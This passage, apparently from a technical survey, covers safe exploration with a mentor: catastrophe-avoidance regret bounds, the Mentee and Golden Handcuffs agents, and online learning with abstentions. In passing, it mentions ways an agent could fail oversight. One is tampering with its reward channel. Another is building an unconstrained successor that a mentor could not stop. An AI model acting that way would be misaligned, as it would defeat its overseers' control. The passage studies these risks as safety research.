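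Without an assumption of this kind, even a very simple mentor can be impossible to follow safely. For example, the inputs between 0 and 1 could be divided into about 31,600 equal sections, with a mentor that takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps has at most about a 3% chance of asking in the secret section, but about 32 inputs will fall there. If it always takes action 0, it dies in the secret section, and if it tries action 1 somewhere, it has almost certainly picked the wrong place. Always taking action 0 would be wrong on only about 32 of the million steps, which would be an excellent record for an ordinary learner, whose mistakes are not fatal.

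### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, but it doesn't guarantee survival. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with sublinear queries, worst-case expected regret goes to 1, which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This is true even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs beforehand.

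The proof again divides the inputs into f equal sections, but now the mistakes are mild:

1. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout.
2. The other action has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section and 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. This is the deepest dip that local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next.
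3. A query in one section gives no information about any other. Where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time on average.

The number of sections, f, has to grow faster than the number of queries, or the agent could ask in all of them. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, or the dips become too shallow to matter. With as many sections as steps and L = 1, even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about 0.61. The proof sets f near the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which lies between these extremes.

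For a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, this again gives about 31,600 sections. Each wrong action has at most a 0.0016% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes nearly half a million of them. A direct calculation gives a survival probability of about 2%.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy can change in tens of thousands of places, and this number grows with the length of the run. The positive results therefore assume a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

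### An algorithm for mentors with simpler policies

Two standard measures describe how hard a class of two-action policies is to learn. Its Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions.

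The difference shows up in threshold policies, which take one action for inputs below some cut-off between 0 and 1 and the other action for inputs above it. Their VC dimension is 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might still be. Smoothed inputs prevent this because the adversary can choose only a probability distribution for each input, and that distribution can give no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, the next input falls in a given interval of length 0.001 with probability at most 1%.

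The algorithm works if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension when the inputs are smoothed. It runs a standard learner called Hedge, which gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At each step:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. It then adopts a policy that gave the right answer, if there is one.
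2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. Either way, the policy proposes an action.
3. The agent looks for an earlier query, within distance r of the current input, in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If it finds one, the input counts as familiar and the agent acts without further help. If not, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each. If the agent acts without asking, the mentor has already taken the same action for an input within distance r, so the loss is at most Lr. Total regret is therefore at most Lr times the number of mistakes.

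The distance check limits the number of queries. Among queries where Hedge had proposed the right action and the mentor gave the same answer, any two inputs must be more than r apart, because otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later query unnecessary. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points at that spacing.

For inputs with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues in effect set r = T^(−2/(2n+1)). Up to logarithmic factors, regret and the expected number of queries are then at most of order

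$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}+D^{n}\Big)$$

where d is the Littlestone or VC dimension and D is the largest distance between any two inputs. The factor 1/σ matters only for smoothed inputs.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and L = 1, r is 0.0001 and the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.01% to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 1%. To achieve this, the agent needs about 100,000 queries, or one every ten steps. The agent in the earlier example also made 100 mistakes, but each carried a 1% risk, so it survived with probability 0.37.

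In the successor paper, Plaut and colleagues show that any learner that makes few enough mistakes in the ordinary setting can replace Hedge. Their new parameters lead to fewer queries but slightly higher regret. The next table gives the run length at which each regret bound reaches 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Original algorithm | Successor |
|---|---|---|
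| 1 | 10⁶ steps | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ steps | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 10⁴² steps | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| Share of steps with a query | 10% | 1% |

The required length grows very rapidly because the agent has to cover the whole input space with queries. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are only barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could improve them considerably.

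The original paper also gives an algorithm with explicit constants for one-dimensional inputs. The agent divides the line into small intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval a set number of times, the agent splits it in half, and any half that contains no earlier query needs a new one. With a threshold mentor, inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a million steps, intervals of length 0.00005 that split after 50 uses guarantee regret of at most 0.01 with at most 100,000 queries. This guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses every input exactly, a setting in which no ordinary learner can guarantee sublinear regret for thresholds. Whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable with a mentor against such an adversary remains an open question.

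### Why the same bound holds for sums

The regret bound applies equally to the sum of payoffs. If the mentor's payoff a_t is at least as high as the agent's payoff b_t at every step, then

$$\prod_{t}a_t-\prod_{t}b_t\ \le\ \sum_{t}a_t-\sum_{t}b_t$$

For example, if the mentor is perfectly safe for two steps and the agent's payoffs are 0.9 and 0.8, the product falls by 0.28 and the sum by 0.3. The extra chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the extra chances added together. (Where the agent happens to do better than the mentor, the proof lowers its payoff to the mentor's, which can only increase the measured regret.)

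The proof first bounds the sum, then uses that to bound the product. The sum is also useful on its own, because payoffs can then represent degrees of permanent damage instead of the chance of a single fatal event. A bound on the product doesn't imply a bound on the sum, because if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, the difference between the products is tiny even for an agent that takes far more risk.

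### Ordinary reward and the mentor's own risk

In the button example, an agent that never presses the button loses half a unit of reward per step in the good world, but its score does not change. Inaction can still be fatal, as it is for a car stopped on a railway crossing. The agent cannot see payoffs, and its guarantee must hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The algorithm copies the mentor instead of doing nothing, and the successor paper uses this to extend the guarantee to reward in MDPs.

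Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per step has about a 0.37 probability of surviving 10,000 steps, and about 0.00005 of surviving 100,000. Over even longer runs, every agent has regret close to or below zero against this mentor, including an agent that causes a catastrophe immediately. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. They add that their rates still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

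Comparing logarithms of the products makes the criterion stricter. Plaut and colleagues use this version in their 2025 conference slides, as does the successor paper. If the mentor survives with probability one in a million and the agent with probability one in a billion, the ordinary difference is below 0.000001, but the difference in natural logarithms is about 6.9. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, every payoff must exceed some positive minimum μ₀. The bound grows in proportion to 1/μ₀, so it is weakest when a single action can be almost certainly fatal.

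### Whether similarity tracks danger

The guarantee depends most heavily on the distance check. Suppose the risk of cancer jumped for any spot larger than 3 mm. An agent that compared spots only by size would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same and reuse an answer that no longer applied. Plaut and colleagues respond that a better description of the inputs would place these two cases far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant query, and doesn't have to construct the description or know L.

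But that distance must be exact. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. An undetected difference can be fatal the first time it occurs. The agent never observes payoffs, so it gets no warning that its measure of similarity is wrong.

The original algorithm is also computationally demanding because it keeps a weight for every policy in its finite approximation. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps and a VC dimension of 5, the upper bound on the number of these policies is about 10²⁸. The successor paper describes its own algorithm as not ready for practical use.

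It may also be impractical to consult a mentor as often as these bounds require. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The agent still needs a measure of familiarity and some familiar inputs to start from. If every input is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible.

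## Regret against a mentor

The catastrophe criterion doesn't measure reward. Kosoy's guarantee compares the agent's reward with that of the best policy for the true environment, but it requires a sane advisor. A more modest aim is for the agent to get about as much reward as its mentor would, while asking for help on a shrinking share of its steps.

Three guarantees take this form, but they differ in where the mentor starts. Cohen and colleagues (for an agent called Mentee) and Ebtekar and Cohen (for one called Golden Handcuffs) compare the agent at each step with a mentor who takes over from the agent's own history. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who makes a separate run from the agent's starting point. The difference matters most after a disaster. Once the agent has pulled the wrong lever, a mentor who takes over can earn no more than the agent does, so Mentee and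 Golden Handcuffs would have no further regret. A mentor on a separate run would have pulled the right lever, so the agent's regret over T steps would be T−1.

### Mentee: deferring while there is something to learn

On each step, Mentee either takes the action that maximises its expected reward or lets the mentor choose. It starts with a prior over all environments whose probabilities a program can compute, and a second prior over a countable set of policies the mentor might follow. Each prior gives the truth positive probability and has finite entropy, so Mentee starts with a finite number of bits to learn. It updates its beliefs about the world on every step, but its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts.

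Let G_m(h) be the information that Mentee expects to gain, about the world and the mentor together, by deferring for m steps after history h. It defers at step t with probability

$$\beta(h_t)=\sum_{m\ge 1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(h_{t-k})\Big\}$$

where η is a constant. The formula resembles the one for Inq, except that the information comes from following the mentor and not from the agent's own expeditions. The inner sum also includes gains calculated on the previous m−1 steps. A good reason to defer for m steps therefore keeps the probability up until those steps are over.

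If the agent's horizon stays bounded, two things hold with probability 1. The deferral probability β goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_t)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

Both results follow from the finite entropy of the priors. Suppose β rose above some positive level infinitely often. Each time, the agent would expect at least a fixed amount of information from some number of deferred steps, and would have at least a fixed chance of completing them. Over its lifetime it would gain infinite information, but it has only a finite amount to learn. So β and the information left to gain from the mentor both go to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor would earn, and it can also predict what its own policy earns because it sees the results all the time. If it kept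 earning less than the mentor would, it would notice and change its behaviour.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely combinations of world and mentor (10 bits of entropy). Across these combinations, Mentee can defer an average of at most 100 times on steps where it expects to gain at least a tenth of a bit. In any single combination, the limit is 1,024 times higher, or about 100,000. The argument would fail for a continuous prior. Cohen and colleagues calculate that if the agent considers every payout probability of a slot machine equally likely, the expected information from one more pull falls like 1/n after n pulls, and these gains add up to infinity.

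Neither result guarantees that Mentee survives. Cohen and colleagues claim only that it explores safely if its mentor is safe, and they admit that poor generalisation could lead it to destroy itself while maximising reward. It would then match the mentor trivially, because the mentor could do no better from that point.

### Golden Handcuffs: making the agent afraid of novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen try to make the reward-maximising steps safe as well. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. It gradually learns from experience that familiar activities don't lead to −L, but still believes that an untested action might. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever lowers the agent's value to at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1.

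The agent hands control to a mentor under either of two conditions:

- If its predicted value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for that step.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for about ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps.

Without the random handovers, the agent might never learn that a mentor has a better strategy. The handovers grow longer because a strategy may yield its reward only at the end. With γ = 0.99, a handover around step one million lasts about 230 steps and follows about 100 steps by the agent, so mentors act about 70% of the time. Around step one trillion, they act about 4% of the time.

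The designer can supply several mentors. Each mentor must know a safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. This is useful because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, people may avoid a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions even if they cannot tell that it is dangerous.

The capability theorem limits how often the agent does worse than its best mentor. For every ε > 0,

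$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\#\{t\le T:\ \max_{\tau}V^{\tau}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\mathrm{GH}}_{\mu}(h_t)\ge\varepsilon\}\big]}{T^{2/3+\varepsilon}}\ \to\ 0$$

where τ ranges over the mentors, leaving out any whose chance of selection is below ε/log T. The numerator counts the steps on which some mentor, taking over from the agent's own history, would do better by at least ε. The best mentor can change from step to step. If one mentor drives well in cities and another on motorways, the agent has to keep up with each where that mentor is better.

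The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. If the probability of a random handover at step t falls like t^(−a), handovers take up on the order of T^(1−a) steps, ignoring logarithms, and the agent's remaining ignorance about its mentors adds a loss of order T^(2a). The two are equal at a = 1/3, where both are of order T^(2/3). Handovers caused by a low predicted value matter less over long runs because their expected number stays below a fixed limit.

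### Why Golden Handcuffs needs a separate safety theorem

The capability theorem would allow the agent to ruin itself. It permits a growing number of bad steps, one of which could be fatal, and after a fatal step no mentor could do better from the same position. The agent would also count as successful under the theorem if it earned high reward by tampering with its reward channel.

The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects event E from the history and the agent's latest action. There is a constant C, the same for all events, such that if

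$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's reward-maximising policy never brings about E before one of the mentors has done so. For example, if E is the completion of some catastrophic sequence of actions that no mentor would complete, the agent will not complete it either.

The proof reverses the construction that forces asymptotically optimal agents to try everything. That construction uses a computable environment that gives the maximum reward forever once the agent tries a neglected action, whereas this proof uses one that gives −L forever once E occurs. Until E occurs, the agent has no evidence against this environment. The agent's prior gives short programs high probability, so if E is simple and L is large, any action that triggers E has a predicted value of −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when some action has a predicted value above −1, so it doesn't choose one that triggers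 E.

The protection ends once mentors have caused the event E enough times. If L is 1,024 times the required minimum, mentors must cause the first 37 occurrences, after which the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing one itself. If the outside world causes the first occurrence of E, the predicted value drops and a mentor takes over at once and can then shut the agent down.

Protection against complicated events requires an enormous L. For an event whose shortest description takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, L must be at least 10³⁰ even if C is zero. But a larger L weakens the capability bound. One term in the bound on the total squared shortfall is 6(L+1)²T^(2/3), and the total cannot exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 216(L+1)⁶. This threshold is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps for L = 999 and about 2 × 10¹⁸² for L = 10³⁰. These are worst-case bounds, and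 the agent might do much better. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether designers can find an acceptable balance between performance and safety.

The paper also acknowledges other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve outcomes that no mentor can achieve because they require superhuman performance. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who later took over the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

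### A separate run from the same start

In the previous section, a self-driving car turned onto an icy mountain road and the catastrophe criterion then judged the mentor on the same ice. Plaut and colleagues close this gap for MDPs. Let s_t be the agent's states and s_t^m the states the mentor would visit on a separate run, with both starting from the same distribution. Regret is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

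Under this criterion, turning off the main road counts against the agent if the mentor would have stayed on it. The MDP may have infinitely many states and contain traps. The agent gets no resets, never observes rewards, and learns only from the actions the mentor shows it.

The proof turns an ordinary learner into a safe one through three reductions:

1. Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step, and let it ask on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random. If the original learner makes R(k) mistakes over k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k)R(k) over T steps.
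2. Add the distance check from the previous section. It limits the harm from each mistake, so the total harm goes to zero as T grows.
3. Use the resulting algorithm in the MDP without changing it. If its total regret by the catastrophe criterion, measured as a sum, is at most R, its regret in reward is at most (T+1)R.

The last step is surprising, since an agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn nothing. It works because the catastrophe guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and the agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same whichever payoff function is used to score it. Plaut and colleagues choose an arbitrary set of states for each step and define the payoff as the probability that the next state is in it. The guarantee then implies that, at every step, the agent's chance of being in any set of states is within R of the mentor's.

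To get from states to rewards, they split regret into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\Big]}_{\text{state-based}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{action-based}}$$

State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor. Action-based regret is the immediate reward lost by acting differently from the mentor in the agent's own states. After a wrong lever pull, all further regret is state-based. Because the agent's and mentor's distributions over states differ by at most R, state-based regret is at most R per step, or TR over T steps. Action-based regret adds at most R if rewards also satisfy local generalization, and otherwise at most one unit per mistake.

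The catastrophe criterion had to require total regret to vanish because the third reduction multiplies R by about T. If R grew like √T, the bound would exceed the total reward available.

For states described by n numbers, and leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on T, regret and the expected number of queries are both at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

With n = 1, T = 10⁸ and constants ignored, the agent makes about a million queries and 100 mistakes. Each mistake shifts its distribution over states by at most 0.0001, so together they shift it by at most 0.01. Regret is then about a million out of a possible hundred million. For larger n, the run must again be far longer to bring the average loss down to 1%.

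Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound has the same exponent, but it applies to infinite-state worlds in which every error is recoverable. Traps therefore don't worsen the rate when a mentor is available, although the two results aren't directly comparable because Ortner and Ryabko's agent learns from rewards without help. Plaut and colleagues think their result may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

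The theorem still assumes that the agent observes the full state and knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the next state is random enough to meet the smoothness condition. When each action always leads to the same state, the smoothness condition allows at most 1/σ different next states, or ten for σ = 0.1. An infinite deterministic world therefore requires the stronger Littlestone condition, which even the class of simple thresholds does not satisfy.

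### The button with a cautious mentor and an informed one

In the wage-and-button example, suppose one mentor never presses the button, while another knows which world it is in and acts accordingly. The table gives the agent's shortfall per step after it has chosen.

| Mentor | World | What the agent does | Mentor takes over from the agent's history | Mentor makes a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
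| Never presses | Good | Presses | 0 | −1/2 |
| Never presses | Bad | Presses | 0 | 1/2 |
| Never presses | Either | Never presses | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the world | Good | Presses | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the world | Good | Never presses | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows the world | Bad | Presses | 0 | 1/2 |
| Knows the world | Bad | Never presses | 0 | 0 |

Only the comparison with the separate run penalises an agent for pressing in the bad world. In the good world, both comparisons penalise an agent that keeps its wage if its mentor would press, but not if the mentor would also refuse to press.

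Mentee can ruin itself here even with the informed mentor. Its prior treats the world and the mentor's policy as independent, so when the mentor refuses to press the button, Mentee learns about the mentor but not the button. At p = 0.9, Mentee presses in the bad world as soon as it acts for itself. Its formula limits the probability of deferring on the first step to about 64%, so it has more than a one-in-three chance of immediate ruin. At p = 0.1, it keeps its wage unless a mentor presses on its behalf. In Kosoy's algorithm, each hypothesis describes the world and the advisor together, so a refusal can count as evidence of danger.

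If L is large enough, the Golden Handcuffs agent does not press the button until a mentor does. With L = 999, the agent prefers a reliable reward of 1/2 if it thinks there is more than a 0.05% chance that pressing leads to −999 forever. The informed mentor presses during a random handover in the good world and never presses in the bad one, so the agent ends up with the right outcome in both. With the cautious mentor, the agent keeps receiving 1/2 forever.

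The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has no earlier answers on its first step, so it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It has zero regret against either mentor in both worlds, even though copying the cautious mentor gives up half a unit of reward per step in the good world.

### Whether matching a mentor is too low a bar

If the mentor is poor, an agent can meet all three guarantees and still perform badly. An agent that always defers to the mentor meets them all, except for the limits on asking for help. Cohen and colleagues concede this but reply that such an agent uses up the mentor's time and can never do better than the mentor. Mentee can outperform its mentor, as it did in the gridworld, because it learns from rewards. The agent of Plaut and colleagues ignores rewards and only tries to predict the mentor's actions, so it cannot look for improvements.

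How strict the standard is depends on the mentor. If the mentor is optimal, regret against a separate run is ordinary regret, the strictest standard in the two-lever example. Under Kosoy's guarantee, an agent can do far better than a mediocre advisor, but only if the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action. A mentor who never presses is not sane in the good world, so Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, but the guarantees against a mentor still do. Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for general computable environments that did not doom the agent to destruction or incapacitation.

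A dangerous mentor is a worse problem than a mediocre one. If the mentor would press in the bad world, an agent that does the same has no regret under any of the three criteria. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs does not protect against events that a mentor causes.

Measuring regret from the agent's own history can weaken the benchmark further, because the mentor may perform poorly from that point. Suppose the mentor is a driver who can't handle ice, but who might be safe because she never takes mountain roads. An agent that has already driven onto an icy mountain road only has to do as well as she would there. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise a related difficulty for their safety guarantee, which assumes that mentors never cause a bad event. A mentor that is safe when it acts alone may not be safe when it takes over in a situation that other policies have created.

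## Counting mistakes and abstentions separately

An agent with a mentor has to keep both its errors and its requests for help low. Learning theorists had already studied a simpler version in which the learner only makes predictions. At each step, an adversary chooses an input and the learner answers yes, no or "I don't know". The criterion counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Most of the theory assumes that one hypothesis in a known class is right about every input, and the learner has to find out which.

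### No abstentions, or no mistakes

In 1987, Nick Littlestone proposed the mistake-bound model, which does not allow the learner to abstain. The learner's score is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force over a run of any length. Suppose the class contains 1,000 hypotheses, and the learner follows the majority of those that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, leaving at most 500, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however long the run lasts, but the ninth may come without warning after a million right answers.

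Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed the opposite arrangement, known as KWIK after the paper's title. A KWIK learner may abstain, but one inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. Given an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, it must satisfy two conditions:

- with probability at least 1−δ, every answer it gives is within ε of the truth;
- it abstains at most B(ε, δ) times, however the adversary chooses the inputs.

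After each abstention, the learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise. Without noise, it can abstain whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree and answer when they all agree. Each abstention then rules out at least one hypothesis, so a class of 1,000 requires at most 999 abstentions.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another, if present, prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a group will fight, and 32 patrons can form more than four billion groups. But there are only 992 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner abstains at most 991 times. If the owner instead followed the majority of the pairs still possible, they would make at most nine mistakes and never abstain.

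Any KWIK learner can guess instead of abstaining, which gives a mistake bound no larger than its abstention bound. Converting in the other direction can make the abstention bound far larger than the original mistake bound. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 inputs has the answer yes. A learner that answers no until it finds the exception makes one mistake, which determines all the remaining answers. A KWIK learner must abstain on each new input until it finds the exception, up to 999 times.

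Both guarantees depend on the class containing the true hypothesis. If all 1,000 hypotheses give the same wrong answer for some input, a KWIK learner outputs that answer instead of abstaining.

### Allowing one mistake

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how many abstentions a learner can avoid if it may make k mistakes. In their model, the learner sees the correct answer after every step. With 1,000 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner groups the remaining hypotheses by their prediction on each input and compares the size of the smaller group with √1000 (about 31.6).

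1. If the smaller group has at most 31 members, the learner gives the majority's answer. If this is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses remain. From then on the learner answers only when they all agree, so it abstains at most 30 more times.
2. If the smaller group has at least 32 members, the learner abstains. Whichever group turns out to be wrong, at least 32 hypotheses disappear, so this can happen at most 31 times.

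The learner therefore abstains at most 61 times. The general formula, 2√|H| for a class of |H| hypotheses, gives about 63. Allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of abstentions by more than 900.

A higher threshold would leave more hypotheses to sort through after a mistake, and a lower one would make the learner abstain more often before one. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg must test every floor in order, but someone with two can take larger steps until the first egg breaks. The steps should become shorter as fewer floors remain. If the learner adjusts its threshold in the same way, the number of abstentions falls to about √(2|H|), or 45.

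If k mistakes are allowed, the simpler method abstains at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. Its main drawback is that it has to check every remaining hypothesis at every step, which is impractical when the hypothesis class H is very large.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses can be a poor guide to difficulty, as the class with one exceptional input shows. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for deterministic learners on each class. Without abstentions, the best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension, which is the greatest depth of a tree of inputs in which each complete path is consistent with some hypothesis. The adversary starts at the top of the tree, contradicts each of the learner's answers, and follows the branch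 for the label it has revealed.

In Zhang and Chaudhuri's version, the adversary also chooses a branch to follow if the learner abstains. For a budget of k mistakes, the extended dimension is the largest m for which the adversary has a tree that forces at least m mistakes and abstentions in total. Each wrong answer uses up one of the k mistakes. The optimal learner computes the worst possible future total for each of its three responses and chooses the response with the lowest.

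For any class of 1,000 hypotheses, this total is at most

$$\max\Big\{t:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le 1000\Big\}$$

With k = 1, the sum is 991 at t = 44 and 1,036 at t = 45, so the limit is 44. The limit is exact for 1,000 threshold rules with different cut-offs.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed by the simpler methods, at most | Mistakes plus abstentions of the optimal learner, at most |
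|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

Permitting one mistake gives most of the reduction in abstentions. If that mistake could be fatal, the designer has to permit none.

In infinite classes, the change can be even more abrupt. Suppose the answer is always yes except on at most three unknown inputs, out of infinitely many. A learner allowed three mistakes never needs to abstain, but if it is allowed only two, the adversary can make it abstain any number of times.

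The same difficulty arises if the best hypothesis is slightly wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if it may be wrong on l inputs, a learner that must eventually stop abstaining may have to make at least l mistakes, even if the class contains only that hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses and one possible exception, their upper bound on mistakes and abstentions together is about 5,400 for a budget of one mistake and 260 for a budget of two. For a budget of zero, no finite bound is possible in general, so a single unknown exception to a rule is enough to rule out the KWIK guarantee.

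### Putting a price on abstention

Assigning a penalty to each abstention combines the counts of mistakes and abstentions into a single loss. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) takes this approach and measures regret, so it does not need to assume that some hypothesis is always right. If the learner always sees the correct answer, KWIK is the special case in which a mistake has an infinite penalty and an abstention has a finite one.

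*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) describes a learner that takes a weighted vote among prediction rules and lowers the weight of any rule that is wrong. A mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss and an abstention adds c. If 70% of the weight favours yes, the learner abstains with probability 0.6 and otherwise answers yes. If the vote is evenly split, it always abstains.

With c = 0.3, the expected loss of the 70–30 vote is 0.18 if yes is right and 0.58 if no is right. If the learner instead followed one rule, drawn at random according to the weights, its expected losses would be 0.3 and 0.7. Abstaining thus lowers the expected loss by 0.12 whichever answer is right. Similar reductions occur whenever the rules disagree, and they can offset the extra loss from not knowing which rule is best. For any fixed c below 1/2, total regret stays below a limit that does not depend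 on the length of the run. At c = 1/2 the reductions disappear, because abstaining then has the same expected loss as tossing a coin.

This strong regret guarantee is a weak guarantee of safety. The penalty c for abstaining affects how fast the weights may change, but it isn't in the formula for the probability of abstaining. When 99% of the weight favours yes, the learner answers yes 98% of the time, even if abstaining carries no penalty. If the other 1% is right about a fatal danger, the learner will probably miss it. Adding the penalties together also lets mistakes and abstentions offset each other, so at c = 0.3, avoiding four abstentions more than makes up for one mistake.

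### Unfamiliar inputs planted by an adversary

A learner that abstains on everything unfamiliar is safe but of little use if an adversary can keep producing unfamiliar inputs. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, therefore charge for abstentions only on ordinary inputs. These come from a fixed probability distribution, but the adversary can replace as many as it likes with inputs of its own choice. The learner doesn't know which inputs are planted. Its error is

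$$\#\{\text{wrong answers}\}+\#\{\text{abstentions on ordinary inputs}\}$$

A threshold rule shows why this helps. Suppose that ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner has narrowed the cut-off to some interval. An input inside the interval divides it in two, and the learner answers as if the cut-off were in the longer part. If the answer is wrong, the cut-off is in the other part, so the interval shrinks by at least half. After 20 mistakes, the interval is less than a millionth of its original length, and the learner starts abstaining on everything inside it. Over a million steps, at most about one ordinary input will fall there. If the learner could not abstain, the adversary could force a mistake at every step.

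The learner in this example needs to know the distribution to tell how rarely ordinary inputs fall in the interval. When the learner knows the distribution, Goel and colleagues achieve a total error of order d² log T for every class of VC dimension d.

In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) removed the need to know the distribution. If the adversary fixes its planted inputs in advance, their algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, up to logarithmic factors, for any chosen α between 0 and 1/3. At α = 1/4, both are of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 each over a million steps, before constants, logarithms and the factor d².

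They also describe a class of VC dimension 1 for which no learner does well against every adversary. For any learner and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions. Over a million steps, a learner that keeps its expected mistakes below one against every adversary must make about 15,600 expected wrongful abstentions against some adversary. Keeping expected mistakes below 1/32 raises that number to half a million. If each mistake could be fatal, the learner cannot make the total risk vanish without abstaining on a fixed share of ordinary inputs. Plaut and colleagues avoid this trade-off because local generalization limits the harm from each mistake.

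### When the learner also has to act

Abstaining protects an agent only if something safe happens in the meantime. Goel and colleagues imagine a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms and a self-driving car that hands control to its driver. If the driver is asleep, the car crashes even though its abstention is recorded as harmless. Yu and Blanchard mention using a conservative default policy instead, which works only if the designer knows one that is safe for unfamiliar inputs.

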